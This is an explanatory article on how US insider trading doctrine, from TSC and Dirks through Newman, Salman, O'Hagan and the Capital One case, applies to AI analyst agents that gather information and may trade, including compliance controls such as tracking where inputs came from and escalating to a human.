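# When public research becomes inside information for AI analyst agents

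## What insider trading law forbids and what an AI analyst agent does

Illegal insider trading in the US means buying or selling a company's securities on important nonpublic information, in breach of a duty to someone. An AI analyst agent is a language model that uses tools to find and combine information and write investment research. Some agents can also place trades. An agent's usual task is to combine scattered facts into a conclusion that other investors have not yet reached. US law generally lets an investor profit from such a conclusion if the facts were obtained honestly, but it may punish the same trade if one of those facts was a secret that someone disclosed in breach of confidence.

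### The rule and its elements

No federal statute expressly bans insider trading. Courts built the ban case by case from a general prohibition on fraud, as the defence lawyers Bondi and Wheatley explain in *The Law of Insider Trading* (2023). Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 outlaws "manipulative or deceptive" devices that contravene the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The relevant rule, Rule 10b-5, does not contain the words "insider" or "information" (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, 1948). It applies to conduct connected with a trade in any security, and it forbids schemes to defraud, misleading statements about material facts, and any other practice that works as "a fraud or deceit" on someone.

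*When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, breaks the offence into five elements. Together they require a purchase or sale of securities on the basis of material nonpublic information (MNPI), in breach of a fiduciary duty or a similar duty of trust or confidence, and with scienter. Scienter is an intent to deceive, which many courts extend to recklessness. A shareholder who learns a secret that persuades her to keep her shares has generally committed no offence, because she has neither bought nor sold. An agent that only writes reports makes no trade either, but a tippee, a person who receives inside information from someone else, can inherit the duty not to trade on it.

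### How important is "material"?

The test for materiality comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes. A shareholder complained that the statement had left out facts about who controlled the company and how good the proposed deal was. The appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court found this too loose, since managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". For a fact to be material, the Court required a substantial likelihood that it *would* matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote or, in its other wording, that disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Nobody has to prove that the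 fact would have changed the shareholder's decision.

Under this test, whether a fact is material depends on what investors already know. An unpublished count of a retailer's customers may matter a good deal a week before the company reports its sales, and hardly at all the day after. The Court also left the judgement mostly to juries, because it requires assessing what a reasonable shareholder would infer. An analyst who labels a fact "material" is therefore, in effect, predicting what a jury would decide.

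Many valuable facts concern events that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a manufacturer, Basic, that had denied three times that it was in merger talks or that any development explained the trading in its shares, while its officers were in contact with a suitor. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule. It applied the *TSC* test to Rule 10b-5 and told courts to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude for the company.

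To see how the weighing works, suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and a bidder might pay $70. If the chance of a deal is 10 percent, the talks are worth 0.10 × $20 = $2 a share, or 4 percent of the price. Suppose the company also has a 90 percent chance of winning a supply contract that would add 40 cents a share. That chance is worth 0.90 × $0.40 = $0.36 a share, less than 1 percent of the price, so the merger talks matter more even though a deal is unlikely. Now suppose an analyst learns that the board has given instructions to an investment bank, which the Court listed as a sign of serious interest, and raises the estimated chance of a deal to 60 percent. That fact increases the value of the talks by $10, to $12 a share.

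An agent can do this arithmetic easily, but the Court set no cut-off for the result. It endorsed an advisory committee's warning that nobody can translate materiality into a numerical formula.

The balancing test came from the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), which also shows how early a fact can become material. In November 1963 a mining company drilled a first hole in Ontario and struck copper and zinc so rich that an experienced geophysicist on its staff had never heard of a comparable first hole. A single hole could not prove that there was a mine, and the trial judge thought the results immaterial until April 1964, when more drilling had confirmed them. The appeals court disagreed and held that insiders who had bought shares or options from November onwards had broken the law. The shares closed at $17⅜ on the day drilling began and sold at $58¼ by mid-May 1964.

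### When information counts as public

The same case also addressed how soon insiders may trade after news is released. The Ontario government released news of the strike at 9:40 a.m. on 16 April 1964. The company read its statement to the financial press from 10:00 until about 10:15, a brokerage's private wire carried it at 10:29, and the Dow Jones ticker carried it at 10:54. A director named Coates left the press conference and, shortly before 10:20, telephoned his son-in-law, a broker, to order 2,000 shares. The Second Circuit held that he had bought too soon, because insiders should have waited until the news could be expected on the Dow Jones tape, then the medium with the widest reach.

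Under one test, information is public once it has been broadly disseminated to investors, and Bondi and Wheatley report that the SEC has held to this test. Courts have also accepted a second test, under which information is public once trading has worked it fully into the share price, even if few people know it, because no further profit can be made from it. Neither test sets a fixed waiting period, and courts have found anything from fifteen minutes to several days sufficient.

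Facts that anyone could find but almost nobody has found are the troublesome category for an AI analyst agent. In *United States v. Royer* (2008), a former FBI agent who had used confidential details of investigations to bet against companies' shares argued that much of the material was public. The trial judge told the jury that a fact does not become public merely because a person who knows where to look can find it; it must be "readily available, broadly disseminated, or the like". The Second Circuit upheld the conviction but said the instruction might not suit every case. Bondi and Wheatley think it is outdated, since a search engine can make one post on an obscure website readily available. Their objection is reasonable, but it has an odd consequence. If the best search tool sets the standard, more information counts as "public" each time agents improve, even though most investors know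 no more than before.

Other information was public from the start. Bondi and Wheatley give the example of watching from a public road as trucks leave a warehouse, to judge demand for a product. The company may guard its sales figures, but what passers-by can see is not secret, and an investor may rely on it before the price reflects it. The observer's position can complicate matters, however. The SEC once charged freight-yard employees and their relatives with insider trading after the employees noticed unusual daytime tours by people in business dress and guessed that someone was buying the railway, and the group traded on that guess.

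### Knowing more than others is not an offence

Trading on information that is plainly material and nonpublic is not illegal by itself. The leading case concerns Chiarella, who worked in the composing room of a New York firm that printed announcements of takeover bids. The bidders left their targets' names blank or used false ones until the last night, but he worked out the real names from other details in the documents. He bought the targets' shares, sold them once the bids were public, and made slightly more than $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him after the judge told it, in effect, to ask whether he had used material information that he knew other traders could not get.

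In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The Court reasoned that silence is fraud only when a person has a duty to speak, and that this duty arises from a relationship of trust. Chiarella was a stranger to the people who sold him their shares. Upholding his conviction would have meant recognising "a general duty between all participants in market transactions" to forgo trading on nonpublic information. The Court declined to do so, adding that not every instance of financial unfairness is fraud.

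Chiarella won because he owed the sellers no duty, and because the prosecution had never put to the jury the theory that he had cheated the bidders whose papers he was handling. His cleverness in filling in the blanks did not affect the result. The Court left the theory about the bidders open and accepted it in 1997 as the misappropriation theory, so a printer who did the same today would be in a much worse legal position. An agent that works out blanked-out names from context is using Chiarella's method, and if the document was off limits for trading, working out the names does not change that.

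Trading can also be unlawful without a breach of duty. Under a separate SEC rule, this can happen when the information concerns a tender offer, which is a public bid to shareholders for their shares. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a man was accused of hacking into a computer system to read a company's earnings before their release. The Second Circuit held that a trader who lies to get information can commit fraud without owing anyone a fiduciary duty. The court said that misrepresenting one's identity to get past a barrier to information is plainly deceptive.

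### Awareness and use

Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, a trade is "on the basis of" material nonpublic information if the trader "was aware" of the information when she made the trade. Her other motives are generally no defence, even if she had already decided to sell for good reasons before she learned a secret that also favoured selling.

Courts have disagreed about whether a trader must use inside information or only knowingly possess it. Michael and colleagues contrast *United States v. Teicher* (1993), in which the Second Circuit favoured knowing possession, with *United States v. Smith* (1998), in which the Ninth Circuit required proof of use. Horwich (2024) argues in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid* that the SEC overstepped its powers in writing critical parts of the rule.

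If liability requires use of inside information, an agent's owner can rerun the analysis without the suspect document and offer the result as evidence that the document made no difference. If awareness is enough, getting the same result does not help a trader who knew what the document contained. Michael and colleagues similarly argue that techniques for explaining a model's decisions produce a helpful record but may not be a cure-all where knowing possession is enough for liability.

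Rule 10b5-1 also provides defences. Under one of them, a trader escapes liability by showing that, before learning the information, she had made a binding contract, given an instruction or adopted a written plan. The plan may be an algorithm or computer program that determines the amount, price and date of each trade. It must be in good faith, and she may not alter or depart from it afterwards. Since 2022 the rule has also imposed a waiting period before the first trade of at least 90 days for directors and officers and 30 days for everyone else except the company itself. The defence protects a program that carries out a decision already made, but is unlikely to protect an agent that reconsiders its position whenever it reads something new.

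To use a further defence, a firm must show that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and that the firm had reasonable policies to prevent unlawful trading. The wording assumes a human decision-maker, and it is unsettled whose knowledge counts when a model acts.

### What the agent does, step by step

Financial firms have used generative AI in investment research since at least 2021, when they were using it to collect and summarise financial reports, market data and news, according to *Artificial Insider*, a 2026 note by Manabat, a law student. An agent goes further than a summariser because it decides what to look for next.

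Suppose a fund manager asks an AI analyst agent whether an exercise bike maker will miss its sales forecast this quarter. The agent would work roughly as follows.

1. **Query.** The model turns the question into searches: shipping records, job advertisements, prices in online shops, complaints about late delivery.
2. **Fetch.** Its tools download the pages and files. Some come from the open web, some from paid databases of alternative data, such as card spending or satellite images, and some perhaps from the fund's own drives.
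3. **Extract.** The model picks out the figures and statements it needs and writes them into its notes.
4. **Combine.** It lines the items up by date and product. Fewer trucks left the warehouse, say, and discounts began six weeks earlier than last year.
5. **Estimate.** It turns the pattern into a number, perhaps sales of $410 million where other analysts expect $450 million, with a range of error.
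6. **Report.** It writes a memo for the manager or passes a signal to a trading system.

In practice the agent loops through the steps, since a puzzling figure at the fourth sends it back to the first. The legal problem arises mostly at the second step and is hidden by the third. A downloaded file may carry a confidentiality notice or a licence that forbids trading on its contents, but a line in the agent's notes reading "March orders down 18 percent" has neither unless someone designed the notes to keep them. Michael and colleagues describe a related hazard inside firms, where agents put material from several confidential deals into one shared knowledge base and a model working on one deal retrieves secrets from another.

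Courts have not yet applied the five elements to this process. As of July 2026, according to Michael and colleagues, no reported case had addressed insider trading by or through an AI model, and Manabat found no statute or SEC rule written specifically for it. The Skadden lawyers expect the SEC to examine the people and controls around the model, not whether the model itself had a guilty mind. They expect it to ask who approved each data source, whether anyone knew that the source contained MNPI, how the firm set and monitored permissions, and whether a human reviewed the output.

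### Where the inputs came from and what the output is worth

How the agent obtained each item in the exercise-bike memo is a separate question from how much the memo's conclusion would matter to investors. A forecast that sales will fall $40 million short would probably matter a great deal, and nobody outside the fund has seen it, so the forecast itself is very likely material and nonpublic. If every item behind it came from a public road or an open website, the fund may still trade, because the trade breaches nobody's trust. The fund reached the conclusion itself and, under *Chiarella*, owes the rest of the market no duty to share it.

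Under the mosaic theory, an investor who combines individually immaterial pieces of information into a material conclusion has generally not broken US insider trading law, even if the pieces were nonpublic. Michael and colleagues warn that this protection weakens once any single piece is both material and nonpublic. A restriction on how the fund may use a piece can also make the trade improper.

A compliance filter that checked only the importance of the agent's conclusions would therefore block the best legitimate research, which is valuable because its conclusions are important and not yet known. It would also approve a modest-looking memo based on a leaked order book. The filter should mainly check where each input came from and how it was obtained, even when the input is immaterial on its own. Bondi and Wheatley add a caution to the mosaic theory: if an investor knowingly gathered all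 the immaterial pieces through breaches of duty, a court may treat them together as one material fact, especially if they all came from the same source.

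## Dirks and the analyst's right to piece facts together

Analysts get some of their best facts by asking people inside companies. US law allows many of these conversations, even when the insider reveals something important that investors do not know. The Supreme Court set the test for which tips are lawful in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), a case about an analyst who heard of a huge fraud and told his clients before the public knew.

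### The Equity Funding fraud

In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of Equity Funding of America, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Equity Funding mainly sold life insurance and mutual funds, and Dirks covered insurance shares for a New York brokerage. Secrist said regulators had failed to act when employees made similar charges, and he urged Dirks to verify the fraud and expose it.

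Dirks interviewed officers and employees at the company's Los Angeles headquarters. Senior managers denied the allegations, but some employees confirmed them. He pressed the *Wall Street Journal*'s Los Angeles bureau chief to write about the fraud, but the journalist declined because he doubted that one so large could have gone unnoticed and feared a libel suit. Meanwhile, Dirks discussed the allegations openly with clients and other investors. Neither he nor his firm owned Equity Funding shares, but five investment advisers who heard the allegations sold more than $16 million of the stock.

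Over two weeks the share price fell from $26 to below $15, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading. California's insurance authorities then impounded the company's records and found evidence of the fraud. The SEC filed a complaint against Equity Funding only after that. The company went into receivership, and 22 people later pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. Some of Secrist's allegations proved false, however, as a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument.

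The SEC also brought proceedings against Dirks. It reasoned that anyone who knowingly receives material nonpublic information from an insider takes on the insider's duty, and must either publish the information or refrain from trading. It found that Dirks had aided violations by passing the information to people who then sold their shares. Because he had helped expose the fraud, the SEC only censured him.

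### Why the Court cleared him

The Court reversed 6–3. An insider has the relationship of trust with shareholders that *Chiarella* requires, but a tippee usually has no relationship with them, so a tippee's duty can only derive from the insider's. The tippee takes on that duty when the insider breaches his own by disclosing the information and the tippee "knows or should know" of the breach.

Under the Court's test, disclosure is a breach if the insider "personally will benefit, directly or indirectly" from it. The benefit may be money, a favour in return, or a better reputation that will bring in earnings later. A gift of information to a relative or friend who trades also counts, because it resembles the insider trading himself and handing over the profits. Secrist and the employees who talked to Dirks received no such benefit and wanted to expose a fraud. They therefore breached no duty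 to shareholders, and Dirks could not have taken part in a breach. The Court added that Dirks had not stolen the information and that his sources did not expect him to keep it confidential.

The Court's concern for analysts in general strongly influenced its ruling. Analysts "ferret out and analyze information", often by questioning managers, and what they learn cannot reach every shareholder at the same time. The SEC argued that its rule still let analysts ask managers for details that filled gaps in their work, but the Court found this exception too vague to follow.

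Justice Blackmun's dissent gives a less flattering account of Dirks. On 12 March, eight days before flying to Los Angeles, Dirks reported the full allegations to one institutional client. The client sold about $1.2 million of shares and sent Dirks's firm business that earned roughly $25,000 in commissions. Dirks told the "hard" story to clients who held the stock and a vaguer "soft" one to others. In Blackmun's view, these clients shifted their losses onto uninformed buyers, who were harmed just as much whatever Secrist's motive.

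Blackmun is right about the buyers. The majority replied that unequal information is not fraud, but conceded that lawful trading on inside information may still "fall below ethical standards of conduct". The drawback of the Court's rule is that the legality of a trade can depend on the private motive of someone the trader has never met. The SEC Historical Society notes that the SEC had long hoped to avoid a definition of this kind.

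Lawyers, accountants, underwriters and consultants who receive secrets while working for a company may take on an insider's duty themselves, and so lose the analyst's freedom, if the company expects confidentiality. An AI analyst agent that reads a client's files for a bank's deal team is therefore in a different position from one that interviews the same client's managers for a research note.

### What a remote tippee must know

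Dirks spoke to his source directly, but many tips pass through several people. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Newman and Chiasson* (2014) dealt with two fund managers at the end of such chains. An employee in Dell's investor relations department gave early earnings figures to an analyst named Goyal, who told a second analyst. The second analyst told his manager, Newman, and a third analyst, who told his own manager, Chiasson. Figures from the chip company NVIDIA reached the two men by a similar route, which began with a tip between acquaintances from church. Newman's fund made about $4 million and Chiasson's about $68 million.

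A jury convicted both men, but the Second Circuit threw out the convictions for two reasons. The first was that the government had not shown that the insiders gained anything. Goyal had given the Dell employee career advice and help with his résumé, but he testified that he would have done so anyway, and he had started more than a year before the tips. If this was a benefit, the court wrote, "practically anything would qualify". It held that friendship could be evidence of a benefit only if the relationship was "meaningfully close" and led to an exchange with at least a potential gain of money or something similarly valuable.

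The second reason concerned what the tippees knew. Since a disclosure is a breach only if the insider benefits, the court held that a tippee who does not know of the benefit does not know of the breach. According to a transcript in the SEC's files, Chiasson's lawyer had said at the hearing that his client knew the information came from inside the companies, but not that anyone had received something for it. The judges went further and found no proof that either man even knew the figures came from insiders.

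Prosecutors had argued that the updates were so detailed and well timed that the managers must have known. The court disagreed, for reasons that matter for any agent that forecasts earnings. In January 2008, without inside information, Goyal's own model had predicted Dell revenue of $16.071 billion and earnings of 38 cents a share, and Dell reported $16.077 billion and 38 cents. Since honest modelling could come that close, an accurate figure did not prove that someone had leaked it. Dell's own staff also routinely gave analysts similar guidance. The court added that even when detail does point to an insider, it cannot by itself show that the insider had an improper motive.

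Two years later the Supreme Court rejected part of this ruling. According to Justia's *Salman v. United States* (2016), Maher Kara, an investment banker at Citigroup, tipped his brother, expecting him to trade. The brother then tipped Salman, who knew where the information came from. The Court unanimously upheld Salman's conviction. It held that giving confidential information to a relative who trades on it is a breach, even without proof that the giver got anything valuable in return. Eisenberg (2017), in *Insider Trading Law After Salman*, notes that the Court still declined to adopt the government's broader theories.

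*Salman* did not change what *Newman* required a tippee to know. The Supreme Court had already refused to hear the government's appeal in *Newman*. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling's *Supreme Court Pecuniary Benefit Not Required* (2016), this was presumably because the government did not contest the ruling on knowledge, which was enough to free both men whatever the Court said about benefit. Another law firm's note, Vedder Price's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Insider Trading Conviction* (2016), also concludes that the requirement of actual knowledge appears to survive.

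The Second Circuit then loosened the benefit test further in *United States v. Martoma*. Martoma, a hedge fund manager, had paid a doctor for consultations about a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, and the doctor told him the disappointing results before their release. In its final opinion, in 2018, the court held that prosecutors can prove a benefit by showing either that the relationship suggests an exchange of favours or that the tipper intended to benefit the particular recipient, without also proving a close friendship. The court upheld the conviction because the doctor had collected consulting fees.

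Civil cases are easier for the government. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Obus*, which Walker (2012) wrote for the Second Circuit, the SEC alleged that Strickland, an employee of the lender GE Capital, told his friend Black about a planned acquisition. Black worked at a hedge fund and passed the news to his boss, Obus. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Standards for Insider Trading Claims*, the trial judge had dismissed the case partly because the SEC had not shown that Obus personally believed the tip came from a breach of duty. The appeals court revived it, holding that it is enough if the tippee "knew or had reason to know" that someone had improperly obtained and passed on confidential information (Vissichelli, 2013). A jury cleared all three men in 2014, so the case shows only what the SEC may take to trial.

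A remote tippee's legal position depends on who brings the case. To convict him under section 10(b) in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew both that the information was confidential and that an insider disclosed it for personal benefit. He need not know the insider's name or exactly how the information was disclosed. In a civil suit, "should have known" may be enough, and the SEC need only prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the standard the court used in *SEC v. Payton* (2015) when it applied *Newman* to two traders.

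Refusing to ask is not a reliable defence in either kind of case. Justia's *United States v. Goffer* (2013) describes a "double-blind" tipping network that made more than $10 million. The Second Circuit upheld the convictions and approved an instruction that let jurors treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge.

### From "interstices" to the mosaic

*Dirks* protects an analyst who receives even a material secret, so long as the insider breached no duty. The mosaic theory gives a separate protection, which depends on each piece of information being unimportant on its own. Lawyers often cite *Dirks* for both, which makes them easy to confuse. But Dirks, the analyst in that case, had one major fact rather than a mosaic, and the Court remarked that seeing its importance "required no analysis."

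*Abandoning the 'Mosaic Theory'*, a 2014 student article by Davidowitz, traces the mosaic idea to two Second Circuit decisions that predate *Dirks*. In *SEC v. Bausch & Lomb* (1977), where a company chairman had talked to analysts about earnings estimates, the court said that managers may give analysts "non-public information that merely fills interstices in analysis". Three years later, in *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers*, it said that a skilled analyst may "piece seemingly inconsequential data together with public information into a mosaic". *Elkind* also shows the limit of this idea. The company was not liable for some of what it had told analysts, because those facts were immaterial, but the court held that information about its earnings was material.

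*Dirks* left a gap. A manager who gave favoured analysts an early look at earnings to help the company rather than himself might receive no personal benefit and so break no law. The SEC tried to close this gap with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), set out in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000). If a company deliberately gives material nonpublic information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, it must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, generally within 24 hours or by the start of the next trading day. The duty falls on the company, not the analyst, and breaching it does not by itself amount to fraud under Rule 10b-5.

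The SEC wrote its rule so that a company may still give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, unknown to the company, the fact completes a "'mosaic' of information that, taken together, is material". But the company cannot make a material fact immaterial "simply by breaking it into ostensibly non-material pieces". A manager who privately tells an analyst, even by hinting, that earnings will be higher than, lower than or the same as forecast has probably broken the rule.

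Whether a fact is material depends on how important a reasonable investor would consider it, not on how important it is to the analyst who understands it best. The SEC said explicitly that analysts may draw material conclusions from facts whose significance other people would miss. If an agent notices that a change in a supplier's delivery hours predicts a factory closure, its insight does not turn the delivery hours into inside information. The rule is much less helpful for borderline facts, because the SEC refused to write a fixed list of what is material. It named subjects to review carefully, including earnings, mergers, new products, changes of management or auditor, and bankruptcy, but said that none of them is always material.

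Davidowitz thinks analysts should abandon the mosaic theory, because courts have read "material" so broadly that collecting fragments from insiders amounts to illegal tipping. In an example he takes from the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, one Gap store manager's remark about sales is immaterial, but an analyst who collected figures from many stores might have something closer to a material fact. The risk is real, and an agent could collect such figures at a scale no human analyst could manage, but the example doesn't show that the method is unlawful. A mosaic is supposed to add up to something material, and under *Dirks* there is no illegal tip unless the store managers also breached a duty for personal benefit. The case against the analyst becomes serious if he paid them to disclose figures they had promised to keep secret.

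A single piece of information can still defeat the mosaic defence if it is material, nonpublic and obtained through a breach of duty. In *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, Axelrod and Engelmyer state a stricter rule, under which the defence works only if no single piece is both material and nonpublic. Dirks himself would have failed that test, but it is safer as a compliance rule because a firm can rarely be sure that no breach occurred.

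### One tip among many reports

Raj Rajaratnam, founder of the hedge fund firm Galleon Group, made the best-known attempt to use a mosaic as a defence. At his trial in 2011, his lawyers argued that his trades rested on Galleon's extensive research and on information already in the market. But the government had recorded his phone calls, and in one from October 2008 he told a colleague he had heard from a Goldman Sachs board member that the bank would lose $2 a share, when analysts expected a profit. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

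Davidowitz takes the defeat of Rajaratnam and other prominent defendants as a sign that the mosaic theory is eroding. A simpler explanation for Rajaratnam's defeat is that the jury believed the recordings. Even if the research was genuine, trading after the tip could still be unlawful, because under the SEC's rule a trader need only be aware of inside information when he trades.

Some arithmetic shows why a tip is so hard to dilute. Suppose a fund's public research predicts earnings of 40 cents a share, with a typical error of 5 cents. An insider then says the figure will be 38 cents, and his typical error is 1 cent. If the two errors are independent, the standard way to combine the estimates is to weight each by the inverse square of its error, so the tip counts 25 times as much as the research:

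(1 × 40 + 25 × 38) ÷ 26 ≈ 38.1 cents

The tip supplies about 96 percent of the answer. Four times as much independent public research would halve the fund's error to 2.5 cents, but the tip would still supply about 86 percent of the answer. Even when the tip and the public research point in the same direction, the fund uses the tip to judge how confident to be, and so how much to bet.

Prosecutors also pursued expert networks, which are firms that charge investors for access to specialists. Many of these consultations are legitimate. A retired engineer, for example, can explain how a chip works without disclosing anyone's secrets. Legal problems arise when a client pays for current, confidential facts. Martoma met the doctor through such a network and paid about $1,000 an hour. Another defendant, Winifred Jiau, was a consultant for a different network and obtained figures from insiders at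 technology companies. In *Newman*, the Second Circuit noted that Jiau had promised her sources tips for their own trading, and that at least one got into an investment club whose members regularly discussed stock tips. Because Jiau had provided the benefit herself, she could hardly deny knowing about it.

AI makes the supporting research much cheaper to produce. Axelrod and Engelmyer imagine an investor who receives a tip, asks an AI model to analyse the share, gets a persuasive case for buying and later cites that analysis as the reason for the trade. They think this might create reasonable doubt in courts that require proof that the investor used the tip. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), for example, the Eleventh Circuit held that when an insider trades while possessing inside information, there is a strong inference that the insider used it, but the insider may rebut that inference with evidence.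 But the AI analysis is more likely to help the prosecution if records show that the investor received the tip at ten o'clock and first asked the model about the share at five past.

### A forum post, a leaked memo and an expert's transcript

The agent forecasting sales for an exercise bike maker might find an anonymous forum post claiming that the company's March orders fell 18 percent. The writer might be an employee, a supplier, a customer who is guessing, or a speculator spreading a false rumour. The claim may already be public if enough investors have seen it. A bare figure that analysts could have estimated does little to put the agent's operator on notice, for the reason the court gave in *Newman*. But if the writer says he works in the company's finance department and has just seen the unpublished accounts, the tip has an apparent inside source, even though he is anonymous. He may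 also have expected to profit by betting against the shares before posting, although a post to the whole world does not look like a gift to a friend.

A leaked memo is harder for the operator to explain away. Anyone who opens a file headed "confidential, do not distribute" can see that the company did not mean to publish it. But the agent cannot tell from the text how or why the memo got out, and the legality of the trade can depend on both. If an employee released it to expose a fraud and gained nothing, the trade may be legal under *Dirks*. If the employee sold it, the trade may be a crime for a buyer who knew. If a hacker took it, a court could find fraud even if no insider breached a duty.

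The transcript of an expert call may be the most dangerous of the three, although it looks the most respectable because the fund has paid for it and the network has probably had the expert promise not to reveal secrets. The fund's payment is evidence of a personal benefit to the expert, and the operator knows about the payment. The remaining questions are whether the expert owed someone a duty of confidence and whether he disclosed something material. Warning signs include an expert who still works for the company or sits on a committee overseeing its drug trial, an exact figure for a quarter the company has not yet reported, and a remark such as "you didn't hear this from me". Bondi and Wheatley's compliance guidance for expert networks covers approval before a call, documentation of the meeting and follow-up communications.

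*Obus* suggests how a court would reason from such signs. According to SEC Actions' *The Second Circuit Crafts A Significant Insider Trading Ruling*, Black's case could go to a jury because he was a sophisticated analyst, knew what kind of work his friend did and understood that news of an acquisition would be material and nonpublic. Obus had judged the information credible and knew the position of the person it came from. An agent's notes may contain the same kinds of facts. A note that rates a post "highly reliable, author appears to work in the finance department" records both the likely source and the reason for trusting it. An operator who responded by having the agent delete such notes would be building something like the double-blind network in *Goffer*.

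The agent can collect many of these warning signs, but it usually cannot find out why the insider talked. The Supreme Court said that judges can rely on objective facts, such as payments and friendships, instead of reading minds. Those facts come from bank records, wiretaps and witnesses under oath, none of which an agent has. In *Newman*, the Second Circuit was not convinced that some résumé advice was a reward, even after a six-week trial with cooperating witnesses. A model reading an anonymous memo has far less evidence, so any motive it assigns to the leaker is a guess. The problem would matter less under European and British law, where liability depends on the nature of the information and not on a breach of duty.

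An agent that discarded anything that might have come from an insider would also have discarded Secrist's story. It is better for the agent to establish what it can, namely whether the item looks material, nonpublic and internal to the company, and to escalate it when all three seem likely. To escalate, the agent stops work on the item and passes it to a human compliance officer before anyone trades. The officer may not discover the motive either, but can question the person who supplied the item, take legal advice and keep the fund from trading the shares in the meantime.

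## Capital One and Google employees who mined their employers' data

An employee can break insider trading law without receiving a tip, by trading on confidential data from work. The data doesn't have to come from the company whose shares he trades. Nan Huang, an analyst at the bank Capital One, used its card records to bet on the shares of retailers. In 2026 US authorities accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, of using the company's search data to bet on a prediction market. Huang's case is closer to what an AI analyst agent does, because he queried a large database, combined the results with public figures and compared his forecast with the market's.

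### Deceiving the source

Both cases rest on the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court left open in *Chiarella* and later accepted in *United States v. O'Hagan*, in an opinion Ginsburg (1997) wrote for six of the nine justices. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm that represented Grand Metropolitan in its bid for the food company Pillsbury. According to Quimbee's *United States v. O'Hagan*, he bought Pillsbury shares and call options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, while the bid was still secret. He was not a Pillsbury insider and, like Chiarella, owed no duty to the people who sold him their shares, so his silence did not defraud them.

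He deceived the source of the information. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a company's confidential information is its property, which it alone has the right to use. Someone entrusted with that information who secretly trades on it is "feigning fidelity" to the company while using its property for himself, which the Court compared to embezzlement. The fraud counts as securities fraud because the trader completes it by buying or selling securities.

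Open Casebook's *United States v. O'Hagan* (2024) calls misappropriation "a fancy word for theft", but section 10(b) covers theft or a breach of trust only when it involves deception. The Court therefore held that a trader who tells the source he plans to trade on its information does not violate section 10(b), because he is no longer deceiving it. He may still be liable for disloyalty under state law. If he owes a duty to two sources, as O'Hagan did to his firm and its client, he must tell both.

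Freeman (2007), in *Can Disclosure Set You Free?*, examines telling the employer before trading as a possible defence. Few employees would want to rely on it, since an analyst who told the bank he was about to trade on its records would probably be fired immediately. The rule has also been criticised for protecting the wrong people. Nagy, in *Reframing the Misappropriation Theory of Insider Trading Liability*, argues that the theory the Court endorsed does not reach far enough. An investor who sold Pillsbury shares to O'Hagan lost the same amount whether or not O'Hagan had told his firm about the trades.

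Nagy's criticism is fair to those investors. But the Court's rule depends on who supplied the data and what the supplier allowed the recipient to do with it, which an agent can check.

### Huang's searches

Huang worked in Capital One's fraud department, where his job included monitoring individual cardholders' transactions. He wrote code that searched the bank's database for all card purchases at a chosen retailer, and he copied the totals into spreadsheets. These searches had nothing to do with his job. He ran them for more than 200 companies and made more than 2,000 trades in their securities. Capital One dismissed him on 16 January 2015, he flew to China the next day, and the SEC sued him within a week. A second defendant, Bonan Huang, settled that December.

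Before the January 2016 trial, Nan Huang admitted that the data was nonpublic, that he had traded on it and that he knew he was violating Capital One's policies. The data came from the bank, not from a leak by a retailer's employee, and he deceived the bank by using its database for himself while appearing to work for it. The parties mainly disputed whether such a small sample of each retailer's sales was material.

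### From card sales to a revenue forecast

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Bonan Huang; Nan Huang*, Shwartz (2017), writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described Huang's method. Huang compared past Capital One card sales at each retailer with the revenue the retailer later reported, which gave him the share of sales usually made on Capital One cards. When a quarter ended, he used that share to estimate the retailer's total revenue from its latest card sales. He therefore had a forecast about 30 days before companies typically announce their revenue.

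Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that shoppers have usually made 2.4 percent of their purchases at a retailer with Capital One cards. This quarter they spent $25.2 million there on those cards. The retailer's total revenue is then about:

$25.2 million ÷ 0.024 = $1,050 million

If analysts' consensus forecast is $1,000 million, the trader expects the company to beat it by 5 percent and buys the shares before the announcement.

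A random sample of 2.4 percent of sales can be enough to estimate the total, because its precision depends mainly on how many purchases it contains, not on their share of all purchases. At an average of $50 each, $25.2 million represents 504,000 purchases. If the standard deviation of the amounts is also $50, chance would typically shift the revenue estimate by only about 0.2 percent, or $2 million.

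The larger danger is that the share itself changes. Capital One might sign up more customers, or offer extra cash back at this retailer, so that its cards now account for 2.5 percent of sales:

$25.2 million ÷ 0.025 = $1,008 million

A change of a tenth of a percentage point removes $42 million of the $50 million surprise. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

| Capital One's true share of sales | Implied revenue | Difference from the $1,000 million consensus |
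|---|---|---|
| 2.30% | $1,096 million | +9.6% |
| 2.40% | $1,050 million | +5.0% |
| 2.50% | $1,008 million | +0.8% |
| 2.52% | $1,000 million | 0 |
| 2.60% | $969 million | −3.1% |

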